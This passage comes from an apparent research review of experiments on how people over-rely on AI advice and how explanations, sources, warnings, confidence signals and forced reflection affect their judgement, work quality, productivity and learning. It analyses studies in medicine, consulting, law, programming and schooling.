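Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations made people more willing to follow the classifier but no better at spotting its mistakes. GPT-4V explained whatever label the classifier had chosen, and rarely had to invent anything to do so. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, for example, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor also helped people, which suggests that people weren't judging the content.

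Written explanations still had the best overall result, because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. On those figures, they would raise average accuracy with any classifier that is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, although the overall differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance. Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people made. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, but the most dangerous mistake is missing a melanoma.

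### Do explanations work better for experts?

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time. AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever format they saw. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

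That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it. The physicians were right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not fall by 21 points, as the lay people's did. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though she had relied on the AI completely.

Medical students did the same task, and more of them counted as "deferential", meaning that they got every case wrong where the AI was wrong. However, there were only two or three such cases, and someone with an 11.5 per cent chance of getting each one right would miss them all about three quarters of the time, even if she ignored the AI. Less skilled people will therefore look more deferential by this measure, whether or not they defer.

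Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested explanations on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Where the table gives a range, the follow rate depended on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

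| Format | AI accuracy | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis | Gain over no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often, and they also received more of them because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

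The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but this restriction also removed the cases where the format made the most difference.

When radiologists saw a ranked list of five diagnoses, they followed the first one most of the time, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. However, the follow rates for wrong diagnoses come from only seven cases for the list and four for step-by-step reasoning.

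### Questions that make people feel understood

Some chatbots now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect on 180 people, who each considered three everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy, with three firm requirements for each. Half first answered two questions from the assistant. In two of the decisions, the assistant's recommendation broke a requirement that was still displayed beside it.

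People who had answered questions accepted 76 per cent of the sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61 per cent of people who had not. They also accepted more of the faulty ones, 52 per cent compared with 39. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant had tailored its advice to their preferences. But the gap between acceptance of sound and faulty recommendations was only slightly larger in this group, at 24 points compared with 22, and they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

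Errors were harder to catch when they concerned something the assistant had asked about. For instance, it might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock herself, and then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive a week after her deadline. People accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with this kind of error, and 43 per cent of those with other errors. They seem to have taken the assistant's attention to their preferences as a sign that it had also respected their requirements. The questions did not change how much people said they trusted the assistant.

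### Length and stated confidence

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers often give some indication of which of its answers are doubtful, but its prose may not reflect this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' probabilities with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right.

One study measured calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. People's estimates had a much larger error than the models' probabilities, mainly because people thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

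UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and people can tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. Suppose a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time and a user gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right. She is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell which answers to reject.

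Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, but they measured people's confidence in the answers, not whether people relied on them.

In an earlier experiment by Kim and others, a chatbot answered people looking for medical information and expressed its uncertainty either in the first person, as in "I'm not sure", or impersonally. Zheng and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that first-person uncertainty can reduce reliance. Reducing reliance is useful if the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers, but a chatbot that hedges everywhere will also make people rely less on its correct answers.

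### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources give people a way to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on these results, of how accurate people would be if Theta were right 90 per cent of the time.

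| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Gap (points) | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 74.2% |

When an answer came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction for wrong answers. The combination would still give the best average result with an accurate chatbot.

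Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't click them. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, and they may have been more careful anyway.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Several participants said that links alone made an answer seem more credible, so bad links could increase over-reliance among people who don't open them. People may miss a mistake even when the links are good. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people spotted a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one spotted a claim that contradicted its source.

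Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and only in wrong answers, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. Most people accepted the self-contradictory answers with the figures that refuted them on the screen, so software that pointed out contradictions might help more.

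### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Doctors and pilots use checklists this way, and some doctors take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice about nutrition, for example by making people give an answer before they saw the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

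The skin experiment also tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Half of the participants judged each photograph before seeing it. The others saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who counted as deferential by 19 percentage points. But the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy by the end of the task, for either physicians or lay people. Answering first may have changed which mistakes people made without reducing the number. Cabitza's pooled experiments suggested that it can also make people stick to their own wrong answers.

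Ghosh and colleagues tested forced thinking on longer work. 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft, then judged whether the draft was ready to use. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both seemed no better and possibly worse. Looking for assumptions may also have made people reject more good drafts.

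People liked the other exercise more, and thought imagining a different step was more helpful. Zheng's participants were also more satisfied with the assistant that asked them questions, although it led them to accept more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people choosing a car found AI search more satisfying than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate. A company that chooses features by asking customers what they like could therefore increase over-reliance.

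### Warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to how advice is presented, on about 400 people. They answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. For a second group, words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink. For a third group, the advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

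| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The reminder produced the largest gap and was the only change that widened it significantly. Highlighting made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. They may have rejected more right advice only by chance, but if the effect was real, highlighting would do more harm than good whenever the AI was right in more than about 56 per cent of disagreements. Highlighting may have worked poorly partly because a word's probability differs from the probability that a claim is true. A model can split probability between two synonyms while giving a high probability to the answer they both express.

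The reminder's effect may not be real, and if it is, it may not last. The study made many comparisons, and this one was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The same people also estimated quantities, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture, and none of the three changes significantly improved their use of advice on that task. Half of the participants finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, whereas someone who sees the same reminder every day for months will probably stop noticing it.

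Blanchard and colleagues reviewed evidence relevant to AI advisers that organisations provide, such as an airline's customer service chatbot. They found few direct tests in real settings and drew mostly on related experiments. General warnings are among the easiest changes for an organisation to make, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general, but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods the AI had produced.

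Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and others in which these descriptions helped people find errors and use advice appropriately in three subject areas. An airline could, for example, tell customers that its chatbot often gets refund rules wrong. Unlike a general warning, this gives customers a reason to doubt some answers more than others. The airline would have to find out where its chatbot fails and admit it.

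### A traffic light from three models

A warning could also apply to a single answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians trained to use AI. The design resembled Qazi's earlier trial, with errors planted in the advice for three of six cases. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and all the physicians received the same mix of sound and faulty recommendations.

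Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating, with a coloured light, for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the protocol on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if it is 100 per cent.

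Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85 per cent. If the three models give ratings of 95, 90 and 40 per cent, the average is 75 and the light is red. If the ratings are 95, 90 and 80, the average is about 88 and the light is orange. One very low rating can therefore turn the light red, but two high ratings can offset one that is only slightly low.

The light fails when the models all miss the same error. Suppose each of the three models misses a fifth of wrong recommendations. All three will miss the same error only 0.8 per cent of the time if their misses are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second and third models add nothing. When all three miss an error, the physician sees an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light at all.

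The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should reduce the overlap. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three judges. This may not have mattered much in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to accept them. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake as adviser, it is likely to start out favouring the same wrong answer as a judge, and the case may be hard for the other two judges as well. The trial therefore probably overstates how well the light would catch natural errors.

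False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice. If the light turned red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones, 89 per cent of red lights would point to a real error in a trial where half of the advice is wrong. If only 5 per cent of the advice were wrong, that figure would fall to 30 per cent, and physicians might start to ignore the light or reject good advice because of it.

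The gain of 7.6 points is an average over sound and faulty recommendations, so it already reflects any sound advice the physicians rejected. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, the physicians improved by about 15 points on those. The average can't show whether that happened, or whether the light also encouraged them to use sound advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both.

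### Which remedies have the best evidence?

None of these changes has been strong enough to make people reliably good at judging advice. Ranked by the evidence that they improve judgement, they come in roughly this order:

1. Links to accurate sources. Kim and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, varied the links at random and found that they helped with both right and wrong answers. The main weakness is that most people don't open them.
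2. Signals about which answers to doubt. The physicians' traffic light, wording matched to a model's confidence and descriptions of where a system fails all point the same way. Each needs testing on errors that the AI makes naturally, with separate results for right and wrong advice.
3. Forced thinking. Several experiments found that it reduces over-reliance, but the evidence that it improves overall accuracy is weaker, and people often dislike it.
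4. Step-by-step reasoning for experts. The gain in accuracy was large, but much of it may have come from better answers.
5. General warnings. A reminder to verify worked on one task and failed on another, and a similar notice did nothing for medical students.

Giving lay people written explanations and asking about their preferences both increase over-reliance. These features may still be useful where a chatbot is very accurate and people reject too much of its advice. For a cancer check at home, where one wrong answer could be fatal, a bare prediction with a link to a doctor may be safer than a persuasive explanation.

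## Experiments on the quality of finished work

People who use a chatbot at work usually want a finished product, such as a report, a contract or a working program. To judge the quality of such work, researchers give people a complete task, with or without AI, and score what they hand in.

AI could make finished work worse in several ways. A serious error may survive because nobody checked for it. The work may be competent but generic, with many people handing in versions of the same idea. Or its author may save time by leaving more of the checking and correcting to a colleague. Researchers have found signs of all three problems, alongside large gains in quality and speed.

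### How researchers score a piece of work

Some work can be checked against a right answer or, like a computer program, with automatic tests. For essays and memos, researchers rely on human graders, who should not know which writers used AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders with a master's degree or a doctorate marked essays on blockchain, carbon capture and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Three or four graders marked each essay from 0 to 10 for overall quality and on five narrower criteria. They could look up factual claims.

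Those graders were also more likely to get a bonus if their marks were close to other graders' marks for the same essays. This discourages careless marking, but it also gives a grader who alone notices a false claim a reason to mark the essay as if she hadn't noticed it.

Average quality can rise while serious errors become more common. Suppose that 5 of 100 reports written without AI contain a disastrous error and score 0, while the other 95 score 6. The average is 5.7. With AI, 10 reports contain a disastrous error and score 0, while the other 90 score 7.5. The average rises to 6.75 even though disastrous errors have doubled. If the graders overlook the errors, the average will be higher still.

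### The consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that shows this happening. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. They had good reason to try hard, because the firm would tell supervisors who had done best, and the bottom 5 per cent lost a credit towards their annual bonus.

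About half of them developed a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The other half advised an imaginary chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most. The researchers designed this case to mislead the AI. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained crucial details, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when simply given the instructions and all the material.

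| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

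On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed more of the work, worked faster and scored 30 to 34 per cent higher. When specialists in footwear design marked the same work, they found a gain of 36 to 39 per cent. These percentages depend on how strict the graders are. GPT-4 also marked the answers, and its marks showed gains of only 17 to 19 per cent because it gave the control group 7.1, where the original graders gave 4.4. The gains in points were close to those the original graders found.

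Weaker consultants seemed to gain more from AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that those who scored in the bottom half on a warm-up task improved by 31 per cent with AI, and those in the top half by 11 per cent. However, these figures compare the same people's scores on two tasks. Some people score in the bottom half through bad luck and would have improved on the next task anyway, so the true difference in gains is probably smaller.

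Access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy on the brand case by between 14 and 25 percentage points. The researchers assigned the groups at random, and a consultant who ignored GPT-4 should have done about as well as the control group, so the drop must come from how people used it. If using GPT-4 turned no wrong answers into right ones, it led to wrong answers from about 16 per cent of the untrained consultants who would have been right alone, and 29 per cent of the trained ones. Most consultants with GPT-4 still found the right answer. The training may have made people more willing to accept GPT-4's advice, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

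The wrong recommendations were also well written. Other consultants and business students, who didn't know the right answer, scored each one for coherence and persuasiveness. Among people who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and the researchers estimated an average of about 7 for those with AI. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who judged the memos by how well they were argued would therefore have preferred the wrong ones written with AI to the right ones written without it. These figures are rough because only about 20 consultants in the control group chose the wrong brand, but AI also raised coherence among the much larger number who chose the right one.

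This is strong evidence that unchecked errors can spoil finished work. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers deliberately chose the experiment's one misleading case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also point out that a new model may do well at a task that an earlier one failed.

### Do the gains and the errors persist with newer models?

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants received an email about a business problem from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

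The assistant raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83. The less educated group had completed less than half of a degree or had never started one. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average less educated person with AI would have outscored about 89 per cent of less educated people without it. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations, and less educated people with AI did considerably better than more educated people without it.

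People who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they put little effort into the task. This helps someone who needs a decent reply quickly, but it also means that a good mark doesn't guarantee that the author has thought about the problem, which would matter if the AI had missed something. Cruces and colleagues did not design their task to lead the AI into a mistake, so their experiment confirms the gains on the shoe project but can't test the losses on the brand case.

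AI assistance improved people's work in two earlier studies, but a third found no significant average benefit. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT improved the work of 444 professionals by 0.45 standard deviations and made them faster. Brynjolfsson and others found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer support agents resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour. But when Otis and others gave AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya, average revenue and profit did not change significantly. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, while those who had been doing badly lost. The result may differ because Otis and others measured business performance rather than how good the advice looked. Support agents also find out quickly whether an answer has solved a customer's problem, whereas entrepreneurs may need months to find out that a plan was bad.

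*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but graders who didn't know which students had used it found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality.

Schwarcz and others then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Vincent AI, from vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

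Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, whereas GPT-4 had only a weak effect. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students with Vincent produced hallucinations about as often as students without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. The work done with o1-preview resembles both halves of the consultant experiment, since the same memo could contain better analysis and an invented fact. This is another case of unchecked error, because the students could have caught these inventions but let some through. Vincent's result suggests that better tools can prevent some of these errors before anyone has to check for them.

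o1-preview is an old model by now, and current ones are far stronger. They still can't be left to finish every job alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Hong tested the models and not people using them, so the result can't show whether a user would have noticed the shortcomings and put them right.

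The evidence for gains is thus broad and fairly recent, while the best measurement of the harm comes from a single case and a model released in 2023. To update that measurement, researchers would need a new case that current models get wrong and people working alone usually get right. Such cases have become harder to find, which is a reason to expect fewer errors of this kind, but not to expect users to be better at catching the ones that remain.

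### Better stories that resemble one another

Work can be free of errors and still add little because it resembles other work. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas better on average, but those stories were more similar to one another than the stories written without help.

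This experiment supports the concern about generic work. Accepting the AI's idea helped each writer but made the group's work less varied, as with the voters in the theory section who deferred to the same chatbot.

In the consultant experiment, design students with experience of footwear rated the creativity of about 3,850 separate shoe ideas. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored 12 to 14 per cent higher, but these average ratings don't measure how similar the ideas were to one another.

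How much this matters depends on what the ideas are for. Suppose a company needs one excellent idea and asks ten people for one each. Without AI, each person has a 10 per cent chance of producing it, independently of the others, so the company has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one. With AI, each person's chance rises to 15 per cent. If all ten hand in versions of the same idea, the company's chance falls to 15 per cent, even though each person's work is better on average. If the ten submissions contain at least seven distinct ideas, the company's chance is higher with AI than without it.

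Few groups will be at either extreme. Doshi and Hauser found that stories converged, but their experiment used very short stories and one model, so it doesn't show how far longer or more specialised work would converge. People also add their own knowledge to a company report, which they may not do when writing a story for an experiment. For much routine work, such as a reply to a customer, similarity is harmless, and a company may even want it.

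### Programmers who felt faster than they were

People decide how much to use AI partly by judging how well they work with it. Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident when they had a chatbot, whether or not its answers were right. Programmers have similarly misjudged their speed.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported an experiment with experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on large, mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

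Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

A programmer could easily make this mistake because she does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an AI and correcting its code may also feel easier than writing the code, even if it takes longer.

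The trial is often taken to show more than it does. It had only 16 participants, who knew their projects unusually well and so had less to gain from help. It measured time, so it isn't evidence that the finished code was worse. It also tested early-2025 tools, and METR's own follow-up, which began in August 2025, points the other way. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report these results:

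| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning programmers | Late 2025, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero. Becker and colleagues think both are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

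For example, suppose AI saves a programmer half of the time on a third of her tasks and 5 per cent on the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 20 per cent. If she keeps the tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 5 per cent. Becker and colleagues conclude that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than in early 2025, but that their data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

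Time is also an incomplete measure. Some programmers said they wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other, so the work they produced differed between conditions. Others worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) was running, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

The programmers may have had some idea of where AI would help most while overestimating how much it would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 12 per cent on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. In the terms the previous section used for confidence, their discrimination may have been better than their calibration.

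Self-reported gains have continued to rise. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. METR (2026) got much higher figures from an exploratory analysis of 5,305 records of work with the coding agent Claude Code, in which a language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. For seven members of METR's technical staff, the time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. People may, for instance, give an agent tasks that they would never have spent hours on themselves, in which case the estimate counts hours that weren't actually saved.

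METR has since run a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't choose what to submit. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The program's running time is an objective score, so the result doesn't depend on participants' impressions or a grader's taste. But because everyone had an AI, the pilot measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not of AI over working alone.

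### Who checks the extra code?

Making individual programmers faster doesn't necessarily make their team faster. At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed this process at 718 firms, using records of about 300 million events such as code changes and meetings. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all.

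After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. They also found no sign that the pieces had become larger, which could have hidden an increase in output. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

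Chen and Stratton's study is the clearest evidence that AI can shift effort to the people who check the work. It is weaker than a randomised trial because firms chose when to adopt the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the adoption date depended largely on how long security and legal approval took, and that this had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. Their results don't show that the final software got worse. Output may have risen a little, and the reviewers seem to have done their job by sending more code back.

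Better models may not remove the bottleneck. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined the effects of a US export control directive that cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The best model still available to them, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on a standard coding test. The researchers compared the share of pull requests that Fable 5 users got merged into the product before, during and after the interruption with the share for programmers who had never used Fable 5. They concluded that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done.

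This result seems to conflict with METR's pilot, in which the better model saved almost half of the time. Both can be right, because METR's participants had one goal and an automatic score, whereas a pull request has to satisfy a reviewer and fit in with everyone else's code. Programmers may also attempt harder changes when they have a better model, which would keep the share that gets merged about the same even as their work improved. Some programmers merge their own code without review, so the researchers examined 2,019 pull requests to see who had merged each one and whether another person had approved it.

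A company's code reviewers spend part of their time catching errors that the authors missed. The company can reduce that time by asking authors to check and test their code before they submit it, or by buying tools that make fewer mistakes. If it only tells reviewers to approve code faster, it will ship more software, but also some of the errors that reviewers now send back.

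## Experiments on skill once the AI is removed

A person has to know something about programs or contracts to catch a chatbot's mistakes in them. People gain this knowledge largely by doing the work, so those who hand the work to a chatbot may become worse at checking its output. Experimenters test this by having one group work with AI and a control group work without it, then giving both groups the same test without AI.

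If the AI group scores lower, people may have lost a skill, which researchers call deskilling. Or they may never have learned it, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. They may also have the skill but not be trying hard that day. To show deskilling, researchers have to measure people's unaided skill before and after a period with AI. To rule out a temporary lack of effort, they have to give people a reason to try, or test them again later.

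### Maths practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised, then took an exam with no help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 or a tutor version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

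| During practice, pupils had | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17 per cent of the control group's score. The tutor version largely removed this loss but did not raise exam scores, even though its users' practice scores were more than double the control group's.

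The exam counted towards pupils' final grades, so they had probably learned less rather than made less effort. Their most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?"

The chatbot may also have taught them mistakes, because it answered that question correctly only 51 per cent of the time. The tutor version had the correct solutions in its instructions, so it was more accurate as well as less willing to give answers away. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked whether pupils did worse in the exam on problems like those the chatbot tended to get wrong. They estimated that the chatbot's errors would explain a little over a third of the loss, and that the rest would have occurred even without errors, but neither part is clearly different from zero. The trial is good evidence that the plain chatbot harmed learning, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

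Pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job can face the same tradeoff. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

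The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 per cent of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the figure as 17. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). The control group had practised this more, because its typical programmer ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

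Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles.

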